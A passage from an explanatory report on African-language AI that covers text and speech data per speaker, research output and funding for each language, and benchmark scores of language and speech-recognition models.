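| Swahili | First-language only | 4 million | 875 |
| Afrikaans | First- and second-language | About 17 million | 340 |
| Afrikaans | First-language only | 7.3 million | 795 |

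Whether Afrikaans or Swahili has more tokens per speaker depends on whether second-language speakers are counted. Afrikaans has about nine times as many when they are included for both languages, using Ethnologue's total for Swahili, but Swahili has slightly more when they are excluded. Comparing 150 million Swahili speakers with 7.3 million Afrikaans speakers gives Afrikaans about 35 times as many, but this is unfair because only the Swahili figure includes second-language speakers.

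Ninefold is the best estimate of the gap for most purposes, but it is approximate because Afrikaans and Swahili's combined share of the collection is given only as "about half". If their share were between 45 and 55 per cent, the gap would be between about 8 and 11 times. Anywhere in that range, AfirkaLLM has the equivalent of only 15 to 20 words of Swahili per speaker.

According to Adjovi and colleagues' totals, Hausa has about 40 times as much text as Fongbe, but both languages have a little under one word for every ten speakers.

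### Why Wikipedia article counts mislead

African languages have a much larger share of Wikipedia than of Common Crawl. Azime and colleagues put the upper limit at almost 5 per cent of articles. Much of that comes from the Egyptian Arabic edition, which has about 1.6 million articles, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the more than 65 million on Wikipedia in June 2025. Many of the Egyptian Arabic articles are very short pages that bots (automated programs) generated from a database, typically giving a few facts about a place or a person.

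Egyptian Arabic has more than ten times as many Wikipedia articles as Afrikaans but fewer documents in FineWeb-2. This suggests that its Wikipedia article count greatly overstates how much people write in it, although language detectors may also mislabel some Egyptian Arabic text as standard Arabic.

Bots inflate the number of articles much more than the amount of text. Suppose a bot adds 20,000 pages of 15 words each to a small Wikipedia where volunteers have written 1,000 articles of 600 words each. The bot has written 95 per cent of the articles but only a third of the words. Its pages are also less useful as training text, because they repeat the same few sentences with different names and numbers.

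Machine translation is harder to detect because it can produce long articles that look normal to anyone who does not read the language. If nobody corrects these articles, they inflate the word count as well as the article count, and a model trained on them would learn the translation software's mistakes. Adjovi and colleagues did not check their Hausa and Fongbe sources for machine-translated text. There seems to be no reliable count of bot-made or machine-translated articles across the African-language editions, so nobody can subtract them from the totals.

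Word counts are more informative than article counts, but they also depend on when and how the text was collected. Adjovi and colleagues list counts of 99,000 tokens, 622,000 words and 936,000 tokens for the Hausa Wikipedia. The first comes from a commercial service's ready-made corpus, and the last from a corpus dated 2021.

### Recorded speech

The African Languages Lab has 12,628 hours of speech matched with text. Kinyarwanda, Arabic, Luganda and Swahili account for three-quarters of it. Without Arabic, Afrikaans and Krio, the total is about 9,700 hours. Wang and colleagues write that 13 of the 40 languages have no recordings, but their table shows 10 with none, including Kirundi.

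The languages with the most recorded speech are mostly different from those with the most text. Issaka and colleagues attribute the largest speech totals to big speech corpora and broadcast archives, so a single recording campaign can change a language's rank. Kinyarwanda has more than 250 hours of speech per million speakers, based on Rwanda's population of about 14 million, nearly all of whom speak it. Swahili has about 12 hours per million, Amharic 3 and Hausa 2.5.

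African Next Voices, the project that recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages, would change some of these figures. Semafor reports that the recordings come from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and that developers can use them freely. They average 500 hours per language, about twice what the Lab has for Hausa and more than ten times its 44 hours for Kikuyu, though the actual hours may differ a lot between languages.

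The Lab's figures also omit some older recordings. The Lab lists 18.5 hours for Fongbe, but Adjovi and colleagues found one Fongbe corpus with 61 hours. A language with no recordings in one dataset may still have some elsewhere.

Speech recognition requires recordings of many people, and a total in hours does not show how many were recorded. Sixty hours of one person reading the Bible can train software to produce a clear voice, but a recognition system trained only on that voice will work poorly with other accents, other ages and background noise. Adjovi and colleagues identify the shortage of recordings from many different speakers as one of the main gaps for Hausa, even though the language is widely spoken.

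### Labelled datasets

Labelled data is scarcer than text or speech for most languages. Adebara and colleagues gathered public datasets for 517 African languages, including Afrikaans, into a benchmark called Sahara. For 472 of them, the only data was sentences labelled with the name of their language, which are used for language identification. The other 45, about 9 per cent, also had data for other tasks.

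Of those 45 languages, Amharic had the most datasets with 11, followed by Yoruba with 10 and Hausa with 9. Another 36 had between two and eight, and six had only one dataset beyond language identification.

Coverage depends on the task. Sahara has translation data for 29 African languages, data for finding names in text for 27, reading tests for 25 and mathematical word problems for 16. It has data for only three languages for judging whether a text is positive or negative, which a company might do to sort customer complaints.

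Sahara does not include every dataset that researchers have published. Issaka and colleagues mention AfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets in 14 languages, while Sahara covers only three languages for the same kind of task. Sahara has data labelled with parts of speech in only one language, but Adjovi and colleagues found such a dataset for both Hausa and Fongbe. The figure of 45 is therefore probably too low, but the missing datasets tend to cover languages that already have others, so including them would raise the number of datasets more than the number of languages.

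Many of the existing datasets are translations from English or French. Translating a dataset is cheaper than making a new one because the labels already exist, but those labels can be wrong after translation. Adebara and colleagues point out that Yoruba has relatively few adjectives, so a translator may have to turn an English adjective into a noun or a verb. If the English word was labelled as an adjective, that label would then be wrong. Translated questions can also contain borrowed words that speakers rarely use.

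A smaller language can have more data than a larger one for a particular task. Adjovi and colleagues found about 195,000 pairs of matching French and Fongbe sentences but a little over 50,000 English and Hausa pairs, because several projects had worked specifically on translating Fongbe. However, the benchmarks for sentiment, emotion and reasoning that cover Hausa do not include Fongbe.

### How many languages do AI models support?

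*The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 African languages, including Afrikaans, across 20 language models. The published version (2026) gives 41. The paper counted a language if a model's developers listed it in technical documents. Developers of older multilingual models listed 6 African languages for mBERT, 8 for XLM-R, 14 for mT5 and 38 for Meta's translation model NLLB.

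The count is of little use for judging chatbots. Hussen and colleagues found no clear list of languages for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, PaLM 2 or DeepSeek, so almost all the languages in their total come from smaller research models. Chatbots built on those four may handle languages that no document mentions, and a model may work badly in a language it is listed as supporting.

The total was also too low when it first appeared. Issaka and colleagues cite two research models, SERENGETI and Cheetah, that cover about 517 African languages. Neither was among the 20 models that Hussen and colleagues reviewed. If a language counts as supported once a model has trained on some text in it, the number is over 500. Many of these languages, though, have no test beyond language identification to show whether the model is useful.

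Newer models for African languages cover far fewer:

- MORENA, a small model that anyone can download, covers 12 African languages. The South African company Vambo AI released it in October 2026, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*.
- Tether's translation models cover 19 and run on phones and laptops without an internet connection, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*.
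- AfirkaLLM's developers are working on 40.

Adding these numbers to the 41 would probably count some languages twice, because developers tend to start with the same widely spoken ones, such as Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba.

Condia's *Africa’s $180 Billion Question* reports that Google has added more than 30 African languages across its translation, keyboard and voice tools. But a language on Google's keyboard may be missing from its speech recognition, so the combined total can overstate what speakers of any one language can do. The AI that social media companies use to find harmful posts appears to cover fewer languages. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes a TikTok moderator who spent his days watching videos he did not understand.

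As of late 2026, probably several dozen African languages have a tool that ordinary people can use, and about 500 have appeared in some research model's training text. The first number is an estimate because no public list covers all current products.

### Popular figures and where they come from

Condia also states that only 0.02 per cent of online content is in African languages. The article gives no source, and there seems to be no published count behind the figure. It is about a third of the current Common Crawl share of 0.057 per cent, so it could be an older or narrower count of web pages, but this is a guess. "Online content" could also include videos and private messages, which nobody has counted by language. The Common Crawl figure is better to quote because it has a date, a unit and a known method.

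African languages almost certainly make up less than 1 per cent of AI training data, as is often claimed, including by the South African magazine Acumen. If a model were trained on 10 trillion tokens that included all of AfirkaLLM's text once, African languages would make up about 0.19 per cent of its training data. The exact share for any leading commercial model is unknown because the companies do not publish it.

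Issaka and colleagues write that 88 per cent of African languages are severely underrepresented or completely ignored in language technology, citing a 2020 study by Joshi and colleagues. But that study puts 88.17 per cent of all the world's languages in its lowest class, so Issaka and colleagues seem to have applied a global figure to Africa by mistake. The true African share may be similar. In Sahara, which covers public datasets in 517 African languages, 91 per cent of the languages had nothing beyond language identification. Sahara leaves out some 1,500 other African languages, most of which probably have even less.

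## Which African languages do researchers study?

Researchers have written far more about Amharic than about Nigerian Pidgin, although Pidgin has more speakers. Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, found 204 NLP papers that name Amharic and 25 that name Nigerian Pidgin. Their figures show a moderate connection between how many people speak a language and how much research there is on it, although they conclude that there is little or no direct connection. Alabi and colleagues found a stronger connection. Of the 20 African languages that appear in the most papers, 11 are also among the 20 most widely spoken.

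Even the largest African languages get little attention from researchers by world standards. Issaka and colleagues searched academic databases for papers on multilingual large language models and compared mentions of the top ten world languages with mentions of the top ten African ones. For every paper on the African languages, Google Scholar had 20 on the world languages, and the library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had 70.

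### How the two surveys chose their papers

For the preprint of their survey, Alabi and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "Africa", the name of an African country or one of 53 African languages covered by Meta's translation model NLLB-200. They limited the search to papers from 2019 to November 2024 in leading conferences, journals and workshops and one preprint archive, then added 230 papers that experts recommended. They used GPT-4o to discard papers unrelated to AI. After reading the rest and recording which languages each one covered, they had 734 papers. For the published version, they analysed 884.

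Belay and colleagues covered a longer period, from 2005 to July 2025, and searched for many more languages. Their search terms were the 517 language names from the language detector AfroLID, along with country names, adjectives such as "Ethiopian" and organisations such as Masakhane. They found 36,494 papers in Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, but most were irrelevant, since an abstract can mention Kenya without being about a Kenyan language. GPT-4.1 mini classified 1,630 of the papers as relevant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 2,281 as relevant. People then checked those 2,281 and accepted 1,902.

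The paper also gives a total of 2,200 in the captions of its charts on funders and institutions, but its appendix bases the same counts on 1,902 papers. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger number probably dates from before the human check, when there were 2,281 candidates, so 1,902 is the better figure.

Even that total may be slightly too high. The two databases supplied 21,821 and 14,674 papers, 36,495 in all, so removing duplicates took out just one paper. The overlap should have been far larger, because Semantic Scholar includes papers from the Anthology. Some papers may be counted twice, unless the team had already removed the overlap from one of the two figures. The survey also misses some papers. When Belay and colleagues gathered 50 relevant papers by hand, three were missing from the collection.

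### Papers per speaker

Belay and colleagues list the 17 languages with more than 20 papers each. The list includes Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin but no variety of Arabic, although some of the 1,902 papers are about Arabic. The last column shows the number of papers divided by the number of speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Papers | Papers per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57 | 204 | 3.6 |
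| Swahili | 150 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Twi | 9 | 105 | 11.7 |
| Yoruba | 46 | 84 | 1.8 |
| Hausa | 77 | 73 | 0.9 |
| Afrikaans | 7 | 47 | 6.7 |
| Oromo | 37 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Zulu | 27 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Igbo | 31 | 39 | 1.3 |
| Wolof | 5 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Sesotho | 6 | 28 | 4.7 |
| Xhosa | 19 | 28 | 1.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Sepedi | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Tigrinya | 9 | 24 | 2.7 |
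| Setswana | 14 | 24 | 1.7 |

By these figures, Amharic has about 17 times as many papers per speaker as Nigerian Pidgin. The ratio falls to about 13 with Ethnologue's figure of 78 million Amharic speakers. It falls to about nine with the table's figure for Amharic if Pidgin has only about 60 million speakers, as some counts suggest. If only first-language speakers count, about 39 million for Amharic and about 5 million for Pidgin, the gap disappears and both languages have about five papers per million speakers. Counting second-language speakers is still fairer, but most of the gap then comes from people who also speak another African language, such as Yoruba or Igbo, and may be able to use tools in that language.

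The high figures for small languages partly result from how the table was compiled. A language with 5 million speakers needs at least 21 papers to be included, so its figure cannot be lower than 4.2 per million. Small languages with only two or three papers are left out. The Afrikaans figure is also too high, because it is based only on the 7 million first-language speakers. With all speakers included, about 17 million, the figure is 2.8 papers per million.

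Twi, a language of Ghana, has surprisingly many papers, more than Yoruba or Hausa. Its count may be too high if the software matched parts of words, because "Twi" would also have matched "Twitter", and many papers on African languages analyse Twitter posts. Nigerian Pidgin's count may be too low, since some researchers call the language Naija or simply Pidgin.

Researchers also favour some tasks over others. Among the 1,902 papers, Belay and colleagues counted 276 on machine translation and 273 on speech, but only 24 on answering questions and 6 on reasoning. In the preprint by Alabi and colleagues, the most common topic was software that interprets text, and about 45 per cent of those papers dealt with sentiment analysis, or judging whether a text is positive or negative. They suggest that such sorting tasks are popular because the datasets are relatively easy to make. Only 5.5 per cent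 of the papers focused on mixing languages within a conversation, which many Africans do every day. Much of that work was on North African Arabic and South African languages.

### Do speaker numbers matter?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Here one ranking orders the languages by speakers and the other by papers. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a language's two ranks and *n* is the number of languages, the formula is:

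rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (the sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Amharic, for example, ranks fourth by speakers and first by papers, so its *d* is 3 and its *d*² is 9. For the 17 languages in the table, the squares add up to 460, which gives a moderate correlation of 1 − 2,760 ÷ 4,896, or about 0.44 (0.43 after adjusting for ties). Four of the five most studied languages (Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa) are also among the five with the most speakers.

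Nigerian Pidgin alone accounts for a third of the 460, because it ranks second by number of speakers but joint fourteenth by number of papers. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.60. Pidgin belongs in the comparison because it is the sort of neglected language the comparison is meant to identify. But the change shows how much the result depends on one language whose number of speakers is disputed.

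The table's cut-off at 20 papers probably weakens the correlation a good deal. Belay and colleagues searched for more than 600 names of countries, languages and organisations, and found only 184 of them in the papers. Even if all 184 were languages, at least 333 of the 517 languages would not be named in any paper. Most of these are small, so including them would strengthen the correlation between speakers and papers.

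If the table also included 17 languages, each with fewer speakers and fewer papers than any language now in it, the correlation between speakers and papers for all 34 would be about 0.8. This would be true even if speakers and papers were unrelated among the added languages. A table of only the best-studied languages can miss such a correlation, much as a study of professional basketball players would miss most of the advantage of being tall.

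Some of the missing languages would have the opposite effect. Somali has 18 million speakers according to Joshi and colleagues, but it is not in the table, so it presumably has no more than 20 papers. Speaker and paper counts for all 517 languages would answer the question. Until someone publishes them, the most likely answer is that having many speakers greatly improves a language's chance of being studied at all, but is a much poorer guide to how many papers it gets once it is studied.

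The result from Alabi and colleagues fits this view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. They took their ranking of the most spoken languages from LinguaMeta, a language database. The preprint's search looked for only 53 languages by name, most of them well known. If researchers had picked 20 of those 53 at random, we would expect seven or eight to be among the 20 most spoken, assuming that all of the 20 most spoken were on the list. The actual number, 11, is only moderately higher. It looks far more striking when compared with a random choice from all 2,271 languages that appeared in the preprint's papers, which would produce less than one match on average.

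The exceptions in the preprint are mostly South African. Afrikaans, Tswana, Pedi and Tsonga were among the 20 most studied languages, although LinguaMeta lists Tsonga with only 2.5 million speakers. Belay and colleagues attribute such cases to institutional support, available data and language policy. They did not measure any of the three, so they cannot say how much each one matters.

### Papers on hundreds of languages at once

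Alabi and colleagues count a paper towards every language it covers, so one paper on a model that handles many languages can add to the totals of hundreds of them. If ten teams each published a language detector for the same 450 African languages, each language would gain ten papers, even if nobody had written a paper specifically about most of them.

In the preprint, about 20 per cent of the 2,271 languages and dialects, or roughly 450, appeared in at least ten papers. Yet Adebara and colleagues found only 45 African languages with public datasets for anything beyond language identification. Their collection was incomplete, but not by enough to explain a tenfold difference. Most of the 450 therefore seem to have reached ten papers largely because they were included in broad models and language detectors.

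Even with this inflation, over 70 per cent of the languages that Alabi and colleagues recorded appeared in fewer than five papers. CLEAR Global, a non-profit organisation that works on language technology, reports in its overview *Lessons from advancing African language AI* that the 20 most studied languages account for a major share of all publications.

One remedy would be to divide the credit for each paper equally among the languages it covers. A paper on 500 languages would then add 0.002 to each language's count, while a paper on Hausa alone would add 1 to Hausa's. This would better reflect how much work researchers put into each language, but it would undervalue a model that works well across many languages. Speakers of a small language may gain more from one good translation system for 200 languages than from several papers on their own language's grammar.

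Belay and colleagues count only the languages that a paper names in its title or abstract, which creates the opposite problem. An abstract has no room for even 20 names, so their count leaves out models that cover many languages, and such a model may be the only technology a small language has.

The same method of counting explains why Mozambique ranks first on the preprint's map of Africa, which colours each country by the number of papers on languages spoken there. Mozambique has 347 of the 734 papers, ahead of Nigeria with 320. Most of these 347 papers probably concern languages with far more speakers elsewhere, so the ranking does not show that researchers are especially interested in Mozambique. Some people in the north of the country speak Swahili and some in the south speak Zulu, so its total includes research on the main languages of both eastern and southern Africa.

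If 200 papers covered Swahili and another 100 covered Zulu but not Swahili, Tanzania would get 200 papers and Mozambique would get all 300, even if none covered Makhuwa, Mozambique's most widely spoken African language. Swahili may also help explain why Rwanda and Burundi, two of the continent's smallest countries, each have more than 280 papers. Benin, which shares Yoruba with Nigeria, also has more than 280.

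### Who writes and funds the research?

Belay and colleagues found 4,901 different authors. In 2006, 78 people wrote 21 papers, and in 2024, 1,103 people wrote 287. Fifty-two authors had more than ten papers each and another 166 had between five and ten. Together they make up under 5 per cent of all authors.

The University of Pretoria had the most papers (53), followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States (44) and Saarland University in Germany (38). Of the top 20 institutions, 13 are outside Africa, six are African universities, and one is Masakhane, a research community with no campus. Four of the African universities are in South Africa (Pretoria, Stellenbosch, Cape Town and North-West) and two are in Ethiopia (Addis Ababa and Bahir Dar).

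The order below the first few places is unreliable because the list includes some institutions twice under slightly different names. Bayero University in Kano, a centre of research on Hausa, has 12 papers under one name and 8 under another. If these are 20 different papers, it would tie with University College London and the University of Edinburgh, which would put a Nigerian university in the top 20. Several Gulf institutions also rank high, including the Qatar Computing Research Institute with 22 papers. Their work may well be mostly on Arabic, so a ranking for languages native to Africa could look quite different.

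An institution's address is also a poor guide to where its researchers come from or which languages they speak. David Adelani, who built the MasakhaNER dataset with Masakhane, is now at McGill University, so his new papers count toward Canada's total. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* has authors at institutions in Ethiopia, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Britain, Germany and the United States. The figures do show that the universities paying the salaries and training the students are more often outside Africa.

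Even more of the funding comes from abroad. Only 412 of the 1,902 papers acknowledge an organisation for money, computing power or access to a model. The US National Science Foundation appears in 52 of them, Google in 47, South Africa's National Research Foundation in 42, the Lacuna Fund in 25 and OpenAI in 21. The Lacuna Fund pays for datasets, and its founders include the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian government agency. South Africa is the only African state with a large public funder on the list. Nigeria's federal government appears in two papers.

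These counts do not measure how much each funder gave. The Gates Foundation appears in only six papers, although it spent $2.2 million on the African Next Voices recordings alone. A few hundred dollars' worth of free GPT-4 access from OpenAI would count the same as a grant for three years of fieldwork. Universities' ordinary budgets rarely appear, because lecturers seldom acknowledge their salaries as funding. An Ethiopian university that pays its staff to work on Amharic may therefore contribute much more than its few acknowledgements indicate.

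### What the searches leave out

Belay and colleagues included only papers with a title and abstract in English, so their count misses research published only in French, Arabic, Portuguese or African languages. This could make former French and Portuguese colonies look less active than they are and lower the counts for languages such as Wolof and Bambara relative to Hausa or Zulu. Nobody seems to have counted the missing papers, so the size of the error is unknown. The survey also leaves out books, papers with abstracts of only a sentence or two, and linguistic studies that involve no computing, such as a grammar that developers might later use.

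Career rules in African universities make other work easy to miss. NLP researchers usually publish their most important results at conferences, such as the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Many African universities and governments instead reward articles in journals listed in Scopus or Web of Science, two commercial indexes. A lecturer under these rules who presents a new Igbo dataset at a leading conference may get little or no credit towards promotion, and also has to find money for travel and registration. It often makes more sense for the lecturer to publish in a journal that few NLP researchers read.

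Belay and colleagues believe that this leads automated surveys like theirs to undercount African work. The problem is probably worse in the survey by Alabi and colleagues, at least in its preprint version, because that search covered only leading venues and a preprint archive. Semantic Scholar covers many journals, so the wider search had a better chance of finding such papers.

Journal articles can also be missing from the figures on institutions. Belay and colleagues could identify the authors' institutions in only 1,367 papers, or 72 per cent. Some of the other 535 papers had independent authors, but some were behind a paywall or in files that the team could not open. If lecturers in Africa publish more often in subscription journals, as their promotion rules encourage them to, African universities account for a larger share of the missing papers than of those counted, and the true balance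 between African and foreign institutions is somewhat less lopsided than in the ranking.

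## How well do AI systems work in African languages?

The best current AI models answer multiple-choice questions in Swahili and Yoruba almost as well as in English, but small, cheap models do much worse. Many systems also read African languages better than they write them or transcribe conversations in them.

### The main benchmarks

*IrokoBench* contains human translations of three test sets into 17 African languages. One tests inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Another consists of mathematical word problems, and the third, based on an English test called MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

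*AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. AfroBench-Lite, a version that is cheaper to run, covers seven tasks in 14 languages. Sahara, which Adebara and colleagues assembled from public datasets, has 16 tasks. All three benchmarks use IrokoBench's translations, so a flaw in those translations would affect all three.

### Current models

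GPT-6 and Gemini 4 seem to have no published results on these benchmarks. The newest scores come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which uses Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score. The first two rows come from an older Anthropic page that used a different set of translations.

| Model | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
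|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small, older) | 95.7 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (large, older) | 97.9 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 97.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (largest) | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The old and new rows are only roughly comparable because the test changed, but the improvement is so large that it is probably real. Haiku 4.5's 52.7 per cent of its English score also overstates its ability, because guessing among four answers gets 25 per cent right. If the model scored 80 per cent in English, guessing alone would have earned it 31 per cent of its English score.

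Small models still have a large gap in Swahili. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the facts about a language that teachers of early reading need. One question asks how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in *fedha*, the Swahili word for "money" (the answer is one). The benchmark includes 135 questions about Swahili, drawn from Kenyan school materials, and 137 about English, from British ones.

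The best models scored above 90 per cent in both English and Swahili. Qwen3.7 Flash, the best model costing no more than $0.10 per million tokens, scored 96.4 per cent in English and 69.6 per cent in Swahili. Qwen3.5 9B, the best model small enough to run on a phone or tablet, scored 91.7 per cent in English and 51.9 per cent in Swahili. A school without a reliable internet connection would have to use a model of this size.

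The real gap between English and Swahili may be wider than the test shows. Lelièvre and colleagues dropped every question that all ten of their trial models answered correctly. This removed 217 of the 377 draft questions on English but only 85 of the 307 on Swahili, so the English test lost many more of its easy questions. All the questions were also written in English, so the models didn't have to read instructions in Swahili.

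### Results by task

Azime and colleagues compared models on AfroBench-Lite in their report on AI safety readiness. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across the 14 African languages. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, nearly matched it in English at 80.6 but averaged only 43.5 in the African languages. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows which tasks are hardest.

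| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African | Gemma 2 27B, English | Gemma 2 27B, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 31.4 |
| Sorting text by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 |
| Inference | 88.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 43.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 52.1 |
| Academic knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 75.6 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 85.6 | 30.6 |
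| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.5 | 39.1 |

GPT-4.1 lost less than 5 points when sorting short texts into categories, but more than 20 in inference, mathematics and translation. Gemma 2 lost more than 20 points on every task. The translation scores use a different scale, chrF++, which measures how closely the letters and words of the output match those of a human translation, so a score of 47.3 does not mean that 47.3 per cent of the sentences were right.

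Some of Llama 4's scores in the same comparison are probably too low because the scoring software couldn't find the model's answers in its replies. In English, it scored 25.0 on reading comprehension, the same as guessing among four answers, and 11.2 on academic knowledge, well below guessing, yet it scored 97.6 on mathematics. Without the first two tasks, its average rises from 61.4 to 78.7 in English and from 49.7 to 61.6 in the African languages.

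GPT-4.1 may have had a milder version of this problem, since it scored only 73.9 on English reading, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7. Excluding reading only widens GPT-4.1's overall gap from 14.0 points to 14.8.

### Comparison with other regions

Azime and colleagues also report average scores by world region for three older models. The averages cover identifying a text's language, sorting it by topic and answering questions about it.

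| Region | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 61.4 | 69.6 | 77.5 |
| Americas and Oceania | 74.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| South-East Asia | 76.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| South Asia | 79.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 87.5 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 89.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Western and Central Asia | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| East Asia | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 |

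Africa came last with all three models. The African average gives a small language such as Kabiyè, spoken in Togo, as much weight as Swahili, so the models may work better for a typical African speaker than the table suggests. The gap also depends on the task. In reading comprehension, GPT-4o scored 77.0 for African languages and 80.7 for those of the Americas and Oceania, a much smaller difference than in the overall averages.

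### Sahara scores

Adebara and colleagues tested 13 models on the Sahara benchmark, using a random sample of 600 examples for each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 38.85, followed by GPT-4o with 36.94. UBC NLP, the University of British Columbia's language group, maintains an online leaderboard for the benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro led in March 2026 with 55.67 and GPT-5 had 50.03. The leaderboard's higher top scores do not measure progress since the paper, because the two seem to score models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 29.22 in the paper and 21.08 on the leaderboard.

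The 55.67 score on Sahara averages accuracy with BLEU and similar measures, which score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written version, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. Good translations usually score far below 100 on BLEU because a sentence can be worded in many ways.

Sahara's sample of 600 is large enough to compare models on a task but often too small to compare languages. In language identification, that is barely more than one sentence for each of the 517 languages. The mathematics scores also look too low. The best model on Sahara, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 22.34 per cent, while GPT-4.1 scored 59.9 per cent on AfroBench-Lite, which uses the same translated problems. GPT-4.1 is newer, but Sahara also required an exact match, so some correct answers that were worded differently may have been marked wrong.

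Sahara's main results have no English baseline, so they can't show how far African languages trail English. They also don't support the claim in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) that English consistently ranks among the best-performing languages on Sahara. AfroBench-Lite is better evidence for the gap because it tests the same models in English and African languages.

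### Why is it harder to translate into an African language?

In Adebara and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a BLEU score of about 19 when translating from African languages into English. It scored only 9 to 11 when translating from English or French into African languages.

Translating from Hausa into English is easier for a model than translating from English into Hausa. It writes the output in English, the language it was trained on most, and if it misses one Hausa word, it can often infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. To translate into Hausa, it has to produce every verb form and spelling itself, after training on far fewer examples of written Hausa than of English.

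Part of the difference comes from how BLEU scores translations, which is by matching whole words. The Zulu for "I love you" is *ngiyakuthanda*, and "I love them" is *ngiyabathanda*. A model that confuses the two still gets two of the three words right in English, but none in Zulu, where the sentence is a single word. The chrF++ scale gives some credit for matching letters, but Yu and colleagues replaced it with SSA-COMET, which agrees much better with human judgements of African-language translations.

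Scores can also be low because the test has errors. Azime and colleagues attribute Gemini 2.0 Flash's poor Yoruba results partly to known faults in the FLORES translations. But they suspect its low Amharic score comes from how tokenizers split the Ethiopian script.

Sometimes a model does not write in the requested language. When Azime and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it usually answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but it often answered prompts in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara in another language, typically English. They used a language detector to check the replies, so some of these failures may be detection errors.

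Newer models still make many errors in grammatical analysis. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested them on sentences in nine African languages. After seeing one worked example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 82.6 per cent of words the right part of speech. It correctly identified how a word relates to the rest of the sentence, such as being the subject of a particular verb, only 51.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 39.9 per cent of the time. Many fluent speakers couldn't do this analysis either, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models write.

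### Speech recognition

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. They add up the words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, and divide by the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software inserts many words.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested models on unscripted speech such as interviews and podcasts. The table shows word error rates (lower is better) for some of the languages. Omnilingual is a Meta model.

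| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual 7B | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Zulu | 23.7 | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| Amharic | 24.9 | 32.7 | 25.3 |
| Hausa | 26.9 | 50.2 | 28.5 |
| Yoruba | 29.6 | 36.1 | 27.1 |
| Igbo | 42.5 | 45.9 | 28.7 |
| Fulani | 72.9 | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Average of 14 languages | 32.1 | 32.2 | 23.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash got about one word in 13 wrong in Swahili, but more than one in four in Hausa. Sahara-v2, which is unrelated to the Sahara benchmark, had the best average. It is made by Intron Health, where Awobade and colleagues work. To find faulty recordings, they listened to those on which their best-performing model made unusually many errors, then removed about a tenth of the material. If that model was Sahara-v2, as seems likely, this would have removed some of its worst results and made its lead look larger.

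Speech recognition models make far fewer errors when people read aloud than when they converse. *BuzzASR* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model had an error rate of 6.9 per cent on read Luganda, compared with 3.6 per cent on Latvian. On AfriVox-v2's conversational Luganda, the Omnilingual model's error rate was 42.2 per cent. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the large difference suggests that results from read speech are a poor guide to how well models handle conversation.

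AI systems can perform much worse in smaller languages. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), five versions of OpenAI's Whisper had word error rates between 107 and 123 per cent in Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali. The top-ranked system, from a developer called Djelia, still had a rate of 47.5 per cent.

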